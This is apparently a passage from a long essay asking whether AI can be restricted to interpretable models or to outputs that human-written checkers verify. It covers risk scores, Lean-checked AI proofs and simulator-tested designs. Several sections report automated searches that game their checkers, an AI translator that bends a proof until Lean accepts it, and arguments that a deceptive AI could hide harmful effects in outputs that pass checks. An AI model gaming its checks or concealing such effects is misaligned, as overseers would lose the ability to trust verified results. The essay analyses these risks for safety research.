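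Better search could reduce both problems, but it can't help where no short formula exists. Udrescu and Tegmark note that most mathematical functions are far too complicated for any symbolic regression program to find. AI Feynman works because formulas in physics tend to have symmetries, separate factors and few operations. Nobody has found a formula like that for distinguishing cats from dogs or predicting how a protein folds.

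When the data follow no short law, the program still returns its list of formulas, but the error keeps falling slowly as the formulas grow. The user then has to choose between a short formula that predicts badly and a long one that nobody can explain. With Kepler's data, by contrast, the error falls to the level of the noise at four nodes, and longer formulas barely reduce it further.

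## Risk scores and other predictions from tables of data

Many useful predictions can't be derived from a short law. Whether a borrower repays a loan depends partly on illnesses and layoffs that nobody can foresee, so no formula will fit repayment as closely as Kepler's laws fit the orbits of planets. Lenders, courts and hospitals still have to make predictions, and they work from tables with a row for each past borrower, defendant or patient. An interpretable model is restricted to a form that people can read, and a computer sets its numbers from the table. For years the main opaque alternatives were models that add up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees, but large pretrained networks have recently overtaken them.

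### Points, rules and curves

A points score gives each finding a small whole number. In 2017 a group of neurologists and computer scientists that included Cynthia Rudin published 2HELPS2B, which estimates the risk that a seriously ill patient will have a seizure. Apart from the patient's history, it uses only a recording of brain waves:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| A seizure in the past | 1 |
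| Isolated spikes | 1 |
| A repeating pattern on one side, or separate ones on both | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than twice a second | 1 |
| Extra sharp or fast activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |
| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges | 2 |

The total converts to a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − points))

A patient with a past seizure, isolated spikes and brief bursts scores 4 points, which gives a risk of 73%. Without the bursts, the score would be 2 and the risk 27%. A doctor can do this from memory. A computer found the whole-number points that best fitted past patients, which is difficult because fitting ordinary weights and then rounding them can distort the risks.

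A rule list is a chain of if-then statements. Rudin and colleagues had a program search for one that predicts whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18–20, for people aged 21–23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. (Courts care about reoffending, but the data record only arrests.)

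The third form, the generalized additive model, is more flexible. It adds up one curve per variable:

score = base + f1(age) + f2(blood pressure) + f3(temperature) + …

The computer fits a curve for each variable from the data, so the risk can stay flat until age 60 and then climb. If every curve is a straight line, this is an ordinary linear model. The model can also include a few two-variable maps, such as one for age and cancer together. A reader can see from any curve how changing that variable would change the score.

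One popular way to draw the curves adapts an opaque method, boosted trees. Boosted trees build a prediction from many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors the earlier ones left. An explainable boosting machine does the same but lets each tree use only one variable, so all the trees that use age, however many there are, add up to a single curve for age.

### The asthma pattern

In the 1990s a research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But another program, trained on the same records, learned a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. Doctors could explain that hospitals were sending these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk of death. A system that used the prediction to decide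 who could go home would have sent home some of the patients in most danger. The team could have corrected the network for asthma, but they didn't use the network because nobody knew what other patterns like this it had learned.

In 2015, the computer scientist Rich Caruana, who had worked on that project, returned to the problem with colleagues, this time using an additive model. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5. The additive model scored 0.857 and a random forest scored 0.846, so the readable model was no less accurate than the random forest.

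The asthma pattern was visible in the additive model, and so were others. Weld and Bansal describe a sudden rise in risk at age 86 and a fall after 100, which may reflect how hard doctors try to save patients of different ages. To correct such patterns, an expert can set the asthma term to zero or redraw a curve by hand. They can also add a column that records whether a lung specialist has seen the patient recently, then refit the model.

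The first repair, removing the asthma term, would lower the model's usual scores. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, so a model without that term predicts slightly worse on other patients from the same hospitals. Some of the accuracy that an opaque model gains over a readable one could come from patterns like this, and a benchmark can't distinguish it from other gains in accuracy.

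Doctors can also miss a problem like this in a readable model. They noticed this one because the table had a column for asthma. Without that column, the fitting would have given some of the same effect to related columns, such as medication, where a doctor might easily have missed it.

### The Rashomon-set argument

Rudin claimed in 2019 that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is largely a myth for tables with meaningful columns, and that people should stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions. One example was the Florida rule list, which was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that some American courts use. The COMPAS formula is secret and can draw on more than a hundred pieces of information about a defendant.

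The theory behind the claim starts from an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, who noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. For a given class of models, the Rashomon set contains every model f for which

error(f) ≤ lowest error in the class + θ

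where θ is the extra error that someone is willing to accept. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that falls in the set.

Rudin, Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr then considered a large class of complicated models that contains a much smaller class of simple ones. They reasoned that if every complicated model has a simple one nearby that makes almost the same predictions, and the Rashomon set includes a large enough region of the large class, then that region must contain at least one simple model. (Similarly, if nowhere in a country is more than 10 km from a petrol station, any circle there with a radius of 10 km contains one.) And since there are few simple models to choose from, one that does well on past data is less likely to have done so by luck.

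Noisy outcomes are one reason to expect a large set. Suppose chance reverses a proportion ρ of the outcomes, as when a sound borrower falls ill and defaults. Then

measured error = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × error without chance

Suppose that, without luck, a complicated model would be wrong about 5% of borrowers and a simple one about 10%. If chance reverses 30% of outcomes, their measured errors are 32% and 34%. The gap shrinks from five points to two, so a lender who accepts two extra points of error can use the simple model. Noise also makes complicated models more likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. Semenova, Rudin and colleagues argued in 2023 that this leads developers towards simpler classes of model, in which the Rashomon ratio tends to be larger. They had criminal justice, lending and health care in mind.

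Noise makes the absolute loss small, but it doesn't by itself reduce the share of the gain that is lost. If an older method would be wrong 15% of the time without luck, its measured error is 36%, and the simple model loses half the complicated model's gain over it, with or without the noise.

The argument also fails if no simple model comes close to the good ones. Weld and Bansal concede that readable models perform much worse than deep networks when there are millions of inputs, as with images, sound and text. Nearly exact outcomes are also a problem, because small differences between models then show up in full. Even where a good simple model exists, it can be hard for a computer to find, because the number of possible rule lists grows extremely fast with the number of columns. The "lowest error in the class" also covers only the models under consideration, so if somebody invents a better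 kind of model, the threshold becomes stricter and the simple model may no longer meet it.

### How additive models rank

In 2024, Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven standard machine-learning methods on 20 tables of data. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability, which supports Rudin's view.

A year later, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) ran a larger and more demanding test, *TabArena*. They kept 51 of 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks, after removing duplicates, artificial data and tables with no real prediction task. They tried most methods with up to 201 settings each and blended the best results. They then ranked the methods by Elo rating, as in chess, counting a lower error on a dataset as a win. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000.

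| Method, tuned and blended | Type | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1,569 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,532 |
| Explainable boosting machine | Additive model | 1,292 |
| Random forest | Many averaged trees | 1,201 |
| Linear model | Weighted sum | 919 |

The additive model should beat LightGBM on about one dataset in five. It loses 39% of LightGBM's gain over the linear model, the older baseline, and 43% of RealMLP's. Even this rating is slightly too generous, because a blend of several additive models has more terms to read, and a version with default settings rated only 1,202. TabArena doesn't include points scores or rule lists, which are even more restricted.

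So the strong form of Rudin's claim fails on average. But Elo counts a narrow win the same as a large one, and the results of Erickson and colleagues differ considerably from one dataset to the next. In the table below, the best opaque model is the single method that did best on that dataset. The first five rows give the AUC, where higher is better, and the last two give typical errors, where lower is better.

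| Prediction | Linear | Additive | Best opaque | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default on a credit card | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 | 9% |
| Serious trouble repaying debts | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 8% |
| Failure to repay a home-equity loan | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 | 13% |
| Readmission of diabetic patients | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.672 | 29% |
| Whether a driver accepts a coupon | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 | 38% |
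| Noise from an aircraft wing section | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.07 | 23% |
| Accuracy of a predicted protein shape | 5.14 | 4.23 | 2.91 | 59% |

On the three credit tables, the readable model scores at most 0.004 lower, which means that among 1,000 pairs of borrowers, one who defaulted and one who didn't, it puts about four more pairs in the wrong order. Avoiding those errors could be worth money to a large bank, but the difference doesn't seem like a serious loss of capability. For predicting the readmission of diabetic patients, even the best opaque model is not very good, and it orders seven more pairs in 1,000 correctly than the additive model does.

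The results are different for the physical measurements. For the wing, the additive model's typical error is 80% larger than the best network's. The 23% share understates this gap because the linear model predicts so poorly.

Erickson and colleagues don't say why the gaps differ, but the pattern mostly fits the argument from noise. Luck strongly affects whether somebody defaults but hardly affects how loud a wing is in a wind tunnel. The coupon data are the exception, because the additive model loses more than a third of the gain even though people's choices ought to be noisy. A driver's answer probably depends on combinations, such as a coupon for a bar, late in the day, with no child in the car, and a model made of single curves and a few pairs would miss many of these. The coupon data come from a study Rudin co-wrote on readable rules.

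### Pretrained networks for tables

RealMLP and LightGBM are trained from scratch on each table, whereas a tabular foundation model, such as those in Prior Labs' TabPFN series, is already trained. Its developers generate a huge number of artificial tables. For each one, a program draws a random network of causes and effects, computes the columns from it and picks one column as the target. The developers train the model to predict the target for some rows, given the target values for the others. A lender can then give the model a table of past borrowers and new applicants, and it returns predictions without further training.

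This breaks the restriction more thoroughly than boosted trees do, because an auditor has no separate model of the lender's problem to study, only the table and the weights, which number 220 million in the latest version.

These models have improved quickly. RealMLP led TabArena's first full ranking in 2025 with a score of 1,569. In May, *TabPFN-3* (2026) reported 1,723 for a version that uses extra computation on each table. By September, the standard model in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) had reached 1,866. At the end of October, *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) published a ranking led by a rival model, Kumo-Tabular, with 1,957.

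If the explainable boosting machine is still rated about 1,292, its gap to the leader has grown from 277 points to 665, and its expected share of wins against the leader has fallen from 17% to 2%. This is an estimate, because ratings shift as new competitors join. The shift seems to be small, at least over a few months, as TabPFN-3's rating fell only from 1,638 in May to 1,626 in October. A direct comparison also suggests that the gap has grown. Prior Labs found that the most powerful version of TabPFN-3.5 beat RealMLP in 96% of tests, and RealMLP was already well ahead of the explainable boosting machine.

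The gap in the number of wins has therefore almost certainly widened, but the gap in lending scores may not have grown much. If chance prevents any model from scoring far above 0.80 on the home-equity data, a better network will win more often without winning by more. Progress also seems faster when the task is to predict a quantity rather than a yes or no. Cheng and colleagues' model scored 115 points higher overall than the system it was based on, and 336 points higher on the 13 tables where the task is to predict a number, such as a price or a physical measurement.

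TabArena's tests are also easier than real use. It splits each table at random, so the people in the test resemble those in the training data. In practice, a bank lends to next year's applicants, and a hospital may buy a score developed on other hospitals' patients. After applying all their other criteria, Erickson and colleagues excluded 68 datasets that needed a split by date or group, and kept 51. Prior Labs reports that carefully tuned conventional networks still do better than TabPFN-3.5 on tests split by date or group and on very large tables, though by less than before. Those networks are opaque too, so this result doesn't favor readable models, but it means the newest ratings probably overstate what a lender would gain.

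A lender could keep to the restriction and still use a foundation model such as TabPFN for diagnosis, as hydrologists could use daily parameters. If TabPFN beats the additive model by a wide margin on some group of borrowers, a person can look there for the combination of variables that the additive model is missing and add it as a map that others can read.

### Whether readers understand a readable model

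This assumes that people who can see how a model works will understand it and notice when it goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model.

The model used either two variables (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw its weights or didn't. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded prediction in nearly every case. Any difference in participants' behaviour therefore came from how the model looked.

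In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-variable model with its weights were clearly the best at guessing its predictions. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the national average, gave the same result. By the what-if test, a small readable model does what its supporters hope. But the people who saw all eight weights were the worst, worse even than those who saw no weights. Eight weights is few compared with the 56 curves and maps in the additive model for pneumonia.

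Understanding the small model didn't help people use it better. They followed its predictions no more closely than other people followed those of the eight-variable model whose workings were hidden. Yet on ordinary apartments, they would have done better on average by accepting the small model's answer.

More worryingly, people who could see the model's weights did less to correct one of its large pricing errors than people who couldn't. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The difference between the groups was modest, about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second, but it counts against relying on readers to catch errors.

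This effect disappeared in the third experiment, where 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model's. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights were distracting people from noticing that an apartment was odd. In the fourth experiment, they showed some of the 800 participants a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People who saw the weights again corrected the model less, by nearly 0.4 standard deviations, when there was no warning, but the two groups did about equally well when there was one.

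The participants were members of the public using one simple model with little at stake, and a loan officer or a doctor might behave differently. Visible weights also helped the researchers design the study. They found their trick apartments by looking at the weights and seeing that the model put too much value on bathrooms, which they say would have been harder with a closed box. The safety proposal depends mainly on people who look for faults before a model is used, and visible weights helped with that task even though they hindered the people using the model.

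Experts can also misread the charts used to explain models. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists use additive models and a popular tool for explaining opaque ones, interviewing 11 and surveying 197. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted them too readily. Some took the existence of a chart as a sign that the model was sound. This fits an older finding from psychology, cited by Weld and Bansal, that people who hear an explanation for a claim become more likely to believe it.

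In 2022 Andrew Bell and colleagues compared interpretable and opaque models on two real policy problems, in education and housing. They asked people to predict each model's output and to name its most important variable. In this test, the interpretable models were no easier to understand than the opaque ones, and more information about a model sometimes made people's answers worse.

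## Proofs and engineering designs tested by human-written checkers

A bank or hospital that uses an interpretable model relies on somebody to interpret it correctly. Mathematicians and engineers can sometimes avoid this by having an AI propose a proof or a design, then testing it with a checker that people wrote and understand. Nobody has to understand the AI, and often nobody understands the proposal either. How far they can trust the proposal depends on how much the checker's approval proves.

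### A statement to read and a proof to skip

Lean is a language in which mathematicians write theorems so that a computer can check them. This complete example states that two even numbers add up to an even number:

```
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : Nat) :
    2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * (a + b) :=
  (Nat.mul_add 2 a b).symm
```

The part before `:=` is the statement that, for any natural numbers a and b, twice a plus twice b equals twice their sum. The last line is the proof. It takes the fact that 2 × (a + b) = 2 × a + 2 × b from Lean's library and uses `.symm` to swap the two sides. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, works out what the proof establishes and compares it with the statement. Without `.symm`, the sides would be the wrong way round and Lean would reject the proof.

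Lean rejects a proof with even one gap, however long the proof is. An AI can therefore write a million lines of proof using any method. People have to trust Lean's kernel and a few axioms, and read the statement being proved.

Reading the statement takes some care. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. This version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, so people would soon notice the mistake. Accidentally making a statement trivial is more dangerous, because an AI could quickly prove it.

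Statements in advanced mathematics also depend on long definitions. Mathlib, Lean's main library, contains many of these definitions, checked by experts, but not all of them. To read one formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a person would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena Project knows of nobody who has checked them all carefully. Even in a smaller project, the website Artificial Wasteland compared its pages with the 26 Lean files behind them and reported in *The Footprint Moved* that 13 sentences overstated what the files prove.

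The kernel can also be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that the halving and tripling rule always leads to 1. Lean accepted the proof because of a bug in its kernel. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the proof also passed an independent checker, nanoda, because the version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug. De Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, blames a design that puts too much into the part everyone has to trust, and says he knows of no case where a second checker caught an error that the first had missed.

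Lean now comes with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one of them, con-leche, checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds and has a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Claude wrote both con-leche and the proof under close human supervision, so a strict version of the restriction would still require the official kernel, which people wrote and which checked con-leche's proof.

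### What opaque models proved in late 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems. Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that OpenAI's AI solved under 10% of the problems it was given. About 290 of the results came with Lean code, but in around 38 the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. A rule that accepted only machine-checked main theorems would have passed at most 252 of the 722 manuscripts that day, or 35%. Much of that loss may be only a delay, since OpenAI seems to have published before finishing the formal versions. The rule would also have stopped three papers that had no Lean code and that OpenAI withdrew because of a sign error.

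Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n on-off switches and a list of conditions, each involving three of them. The task is to find out whether some setting meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes 2ⁿ attempts. ETH, which dates from 1999, said that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's method, which is roughly

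2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

where C is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so this eventually beats 2^(cn) for any c. But it shrinks very slowly. If C is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the fraction is exactly 1 for 65,536 switches, which is no better than trying every setting. For 2^64 switches, about 18 billion billion, it is still 0.75. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, predicts that no version of the method will ever beat the programs people already use for such puzzles.

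OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly longer running time, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. This bound still refutes ETH, so using only the checked version would have lost almost nothing.

The 6 October release also included a faster way to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. Fortnow lists it among the results with a Lean proof. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps with the schoolbook method, about n^2.37 with the best earlier method, and barely more than n^2.25 with OpenAI's. If n is 10,000, ignoring constants, that is about a trillion, three billion and one billion steps. Another Lean proof in the release settles the unique games conjecture, which dates from 2002 and has consequences for how closely fast programs can approximate the best answers to hard problems.

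Opaque models found all of these proofs. The results show how much such a model can achieve when a checker tests its output, but not whether an AI that people could understand would have found the same proofs.

### Whether people understood the proofs afterwards

People quickly came to understand the refutation of ETH. Within two days of the announcement, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were their own, though they used ChatGPT extensively to explore and formalize them. By then Siggy (2026), a blogger with a doctorate in physics, had outlined the argument for general readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*.

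Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Claude took about six weeks to write a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, which would take a person 48 years to read at 1,000 lines a day. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran most of the checks, says that nobody understands the proof, yet he trusts it more than any other he has seen. One good reason to trust it is that Mathlib already contained a reviewed definition of the hypothesis, so nobody had to rely on a statement written specially for this proof.

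Mathematicians had some experience of this before AI wrote proofs. Lean (2026) describes how Johan Commelin's team verified and simplified a difficult proof by Peter Scholze without fully understanding it. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman objects that believing a result because Lean accepted it is basically an appeal to authority. That's a fair objection if the aim is to know why a theorem is true. The safety proposal only requires people to know why Lean's acceptance is reliable, which they can do by understanding its kernel and the theorem's statement.

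A readable paper published alongside a Lean proof may not explain that proof. In September 2026 OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents to show that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", as Quanta Magazine reported. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean proof doesn't follow the written one. The AI that translates an argument into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, and it may change the argument so that Lean accepts it. They also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics, so a person will always have to do some of the work of comparing a written proof with its Lean version.

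People did little of that comparison for ETH at first. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had AI models compare its Lean proof with its paper. A volunteer read both companies' formal statements but didn't compare them with the papers.

### The cost of a formal proof

Formal proofs used to take a great deal of work. Klein and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took around 20 person-years, or about 10,000 lines per person per year. At that rate, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have taken 1,740 person-years. A person would probably need less time than that, because AI tends to write longer proofs than people do.

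The cost of running the AI is harder to estimate. At around 12 tokens (the word fragments that language models write) per line, 17.4 million lines come to about 210 million tokens. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, writing them once costs a little over $5,000. If Claude discarded a hundred lines for every one it kept, the total would be about half a million dollars. Easier proofs can be very cheap. *How an Open AI System Verified 672 Hard Math Proofs* (2026) puts the total for its proofs at under $300, or less than 45 cents each.

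Running the checker also takes some computing. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the Xena Project's author ran out of memory trying to check it, then borrowed a machine with 96 processor cores. But people's time is likely to be the larger constraint. If an expert can carefully read 100 lines of definitions a day, reading those behind the statement about finite simple groups would take 56 working days, no matter how little computing an AI needs to prove it.

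### Designs judged in a simulator

No kernel can prove that a machine will work, but engineers can often test a design in a simulator. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2025) did this in *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*. Existing detectors sense tiny stretches of space by splitting a laser beam, sending the halves down two long arms and comparing them when they return. The researchers described a very general arrangement of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters, and a search program called Urania adjusted it to reduce the simulated noise. Urania is an optimizer rather than a neural network, so people understood the search as well as the simulator.

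Urania found 50 designs that each beat the best human plan for a next-generation detector for some scientific purpose. The best could survey up to 50 times as much of the universe, which means seeing about 3.7 times as far, since volume grows with the cube of distance.

People have understood some of the designs. Anil Ananthaswamy's article *AI Comes Up with Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* (2025) describes one from earlier in the project that added a three-kilometre ring to circulate the light before it reached the sensor. Rana Adhikari's team could not make sense of it at first, but eventually recognised a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades before and nobody had tried. Adhikari thinks it could have made the existing LIGO detectors 10–15% more sensitive from the start. Many of the 50 designs are still unexplained, and nobody has built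 a full detector from any of them.

Wireless chips are harder to understand. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design* (Karahan and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that designs the metal shapes that guide high-frequency signals by filling in or leaving empty each square of a grid. Even a 20-by-20 grid allows about 10^120 layouts. Fully simulating each candidate would take too long, so a neural network trained on simulations predicts how a layout will behave, and a search program uses the predictions to improve it. The main gain was speed, since the method produces new layouts in minutes and engineers can spend weeks on one. The shapes also go well beyond the regular templates engineers use, and Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, says that people can't really understand them. The neural network is opaque too, so the method meets the restriction only if the final layout passes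 a full simulation or a physical measurement.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for programs. A language model proposes changes to code, a human-written evaluator runs and scores each version, and the best versions go into the model's next prompt. Novikov and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that it found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method, from 1969, needed 49. Anyone can verify the new method by expanding the algebra.

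It also wrote a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, and people tested the rule in a simulator built from past workloads. In use, the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Google chose it over a neural network trained for the same task because the rule performed better and engineers could read and debug it, even though an opaque AI had written it.

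### When a search finds the simulator's mistakes

All of this assumes that a high score in the simulator means a good design. Suppose true quality averages 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10, and the simulator scores every design correctly except one in 10,000, which it scores 50 points too high.

Suppose a simulator inflates the scores of about 1 in 10,000 designs. An engineer who tries 100 designs will probably see only correct scores, and the best design will score about 75. A stronger search that tries a million designs will find about 100 with inflated scores. The best of these scores 125 when it should score about 75, so the search picks it over a correctly scored design at about 99. Trying 10,000 times as many designs has raised the reported score by 50 points without improving the true quality.

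Automated searches have exploited flaws in their checkers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects such cases. In one, a program meant to brake a landing aircraft gently applied a force so large that it overflowed the simulator's arithmetic and registered as zero, which earned a perfect score. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to dozens of mathematical problems. It exploited checkers whose tolerance for approximate answers was too loose, so the researchers had to make the scoring stricter.

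A second simulator with different mistakes helps a lot. If it also overrates one design in 10,000, independently of the first, both will overrate only one in 100 million. A million designs will probably include none of these, so engineers who rank each design by the lower of its two scores will choose the one worth 99. But a search through 10 billion designs would again find about 100 that both simulators overrate. The false Collatz proof passed in much the same way, by using two unrelated bugs in two checkers.

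Engineers can also limit the search to conditions where they have tested the simulator, though this excludes some of the more unusual designs. Before relying on a design, they can measure a prototype. This is practical for a chip, but for a detector with arms several kilometres long, they can test only parts of the design before paying for the whole.

Mathematicians have an advantage here, because fixing a known bug in a proof checker's kernel fixes it for every future proof. Even so, *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a LessWrong post, bets that within a year a flawed AI-written proof will survive at least 48 hours of expert attention.

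### Whether people can check an output that matters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI risk, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that checking outputs can't make a very powerful AI safe to use. He is discussing outputs powerful enough to remove the danger from AI altogether, such as a plan that would stop anyone from building a hostile system. Such a plan would act on the real world, which people only partly understand. It would also have to rely on something the AI had worked out and people hadn't, since otherwise they could have made the plan themselves. People therefore couldn't trace all its consequences beforehand, and an AI with goals different from theirs could include a harmful one.

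In mathematics, people may be able to check a result even if they couldn't have found it. Nobody refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 27 years, yet O'Donnell could explain a refutation two days after the announcement. With a proof assistant's kernel, the small program that verifies each step of a formal proof, people can even check a proof that they can't follow.

In the Arbital article *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Yudkowsky imagines a confined AI that can only submit formal proofs to a trusted checker. He thinks this might be fairly safe, but asks which theorem anyone could use to save the world. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) clearly isn't one, since even refuting it wouldn't speed up ordinary puzzle solving.

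Cryptography offers a closer example of an output that is both powerful and easy to check. Many codes in use today depend on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a huge number. If an AI found them, anyone could check the answer with a single multiplication. But this would confirm only that the factors are right, and Yudkowsky's argument is about the consequences, such as what would happen to banks and hospitals if the method leaked.

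Software security may be the best place to look for a theorem of practical importance. An AI could prove that no message from outside lets an attacker take over a program, and people could install the program widely, which is roughly what Ammann is betting on at ARIA. This would protect against one important kind of attack. But the proof covers only what its statement describes, and an attacker can also exploit flaws in the software that runs the program. Kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that running a verified compression program on many test inputs exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime.

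A milder version of the same objection applies to the engineering designs. If a detector doesn't work, its builders lose money and some years of work. A wireless chip could pass every test of its amplifier while leaking a signal that nobody thought to measure. Such a leak is unlikely when an ordinary optimizer draws the layout, but it would be a serious concern if a capable and deceptive AI did.

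Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for outputs meant to change what people do, such as a plan to persuade two rival governments to stop an arms race. To check that plan in Lean, someone would have to define what counts as success and model both governments accurately enough to prove that the plan will succeed.

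## Language and everyday knowledge: no adequate human-written model

To judge a plan for persuading two governments, a program would need a model of ordinary language and of how people behave. In the earlier cases, people had already written a model that worked to some degree, even if in chess it began as a count of the pieces. People have tried for decades to write one for language and common sense, but the results are so far behind today's language models that limiting AI to fitting or feeding such models gives up nearly all of the gain in capability.

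### Forty years of writing down common sense

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write common sense as logical statements that a computer could reason with. He wanted to record the facts that writers leave out because every reader knows them. For example, Lenat (1995) notes that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table isn't a table.

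Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, explain how the staff found such facts. They took random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader's knowledge. If somebody leads a horse into a barn while "its head" is wet, the head is the horse's, but if "its roof" is wet, the roof is the barn's. The staff therefore recorded that horses have heads and barns have roofs. They then made each statement as general as they could (animals have heads) and entered it by hand in a logical language. The rule that people love their children looks roughly like this:

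for all x and y: person(x) and parent(x, y) ⇒ loves(x, y)

Suppose someone asks Cyc whether a person watching their daughter take her first step is smiling. One rule states that a daughter is a child and another that people love their children, so the person loves her. Other rules state that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that people who see an event know who did what, that an accomplishment by someone you love makes you happy, and that happy people smile. Cyc combines the six rules and answers yes. It can also print every step and the origin of every rule, so a person who doubts the answer can look for a weak rule or step.

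Each rule is true only by default. For example, some people don't love their children. If each of the six rules held in 95% of cases, independently of the others, the conclusion would hold in about 74%. Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long.

The project took about 2,000 person-years. Yuxi Liu's essay *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts the total at roughly 30 million statements and $200 million, or about $7 per statement. It would have cost far more without general rules. For example, under one rule based on biological classification, two groups of living things don't overlap unless one contains the other. This rule replaced about a hundred million separate statements, such as "no moose is a mouse".

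Reasoning was also hard, because a general search for proofs is extremely slow in a logic that can express whatever people say. The engineers therefore added more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoning programs, including one that looks up whether a place lies inside another and one that balances chemical equations. Lenat eventually noticed that the general prover had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and the team switched it off.

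Lenat had expected Cyc to know enough by about 1995 to learn the rest by reading. It never did, and Liu calls the project a failure. Cyc did find paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system for the Cleveland Clinic that finds patients for clinical studies when a doctor types a request in English. But *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception outside Cycorp, the company that owns it, as lukewarm, possibly because the system was closed.

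Outsiders have few measurements of how well hand-written rules perform. In one 2002 trial, Cycorp and two other teams spent six months encoding part of a first-year college chemistry syllabus. Their systems correctly answered between 30% and 50% of the exam questions, which *Project Halo* describes as comparable to the median human. Hand-written rules can evidently perform respectably on a narrow subject when experts have time to prepare them, but nobody has made them work across everything people talk about.

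### Translation without grammar rules

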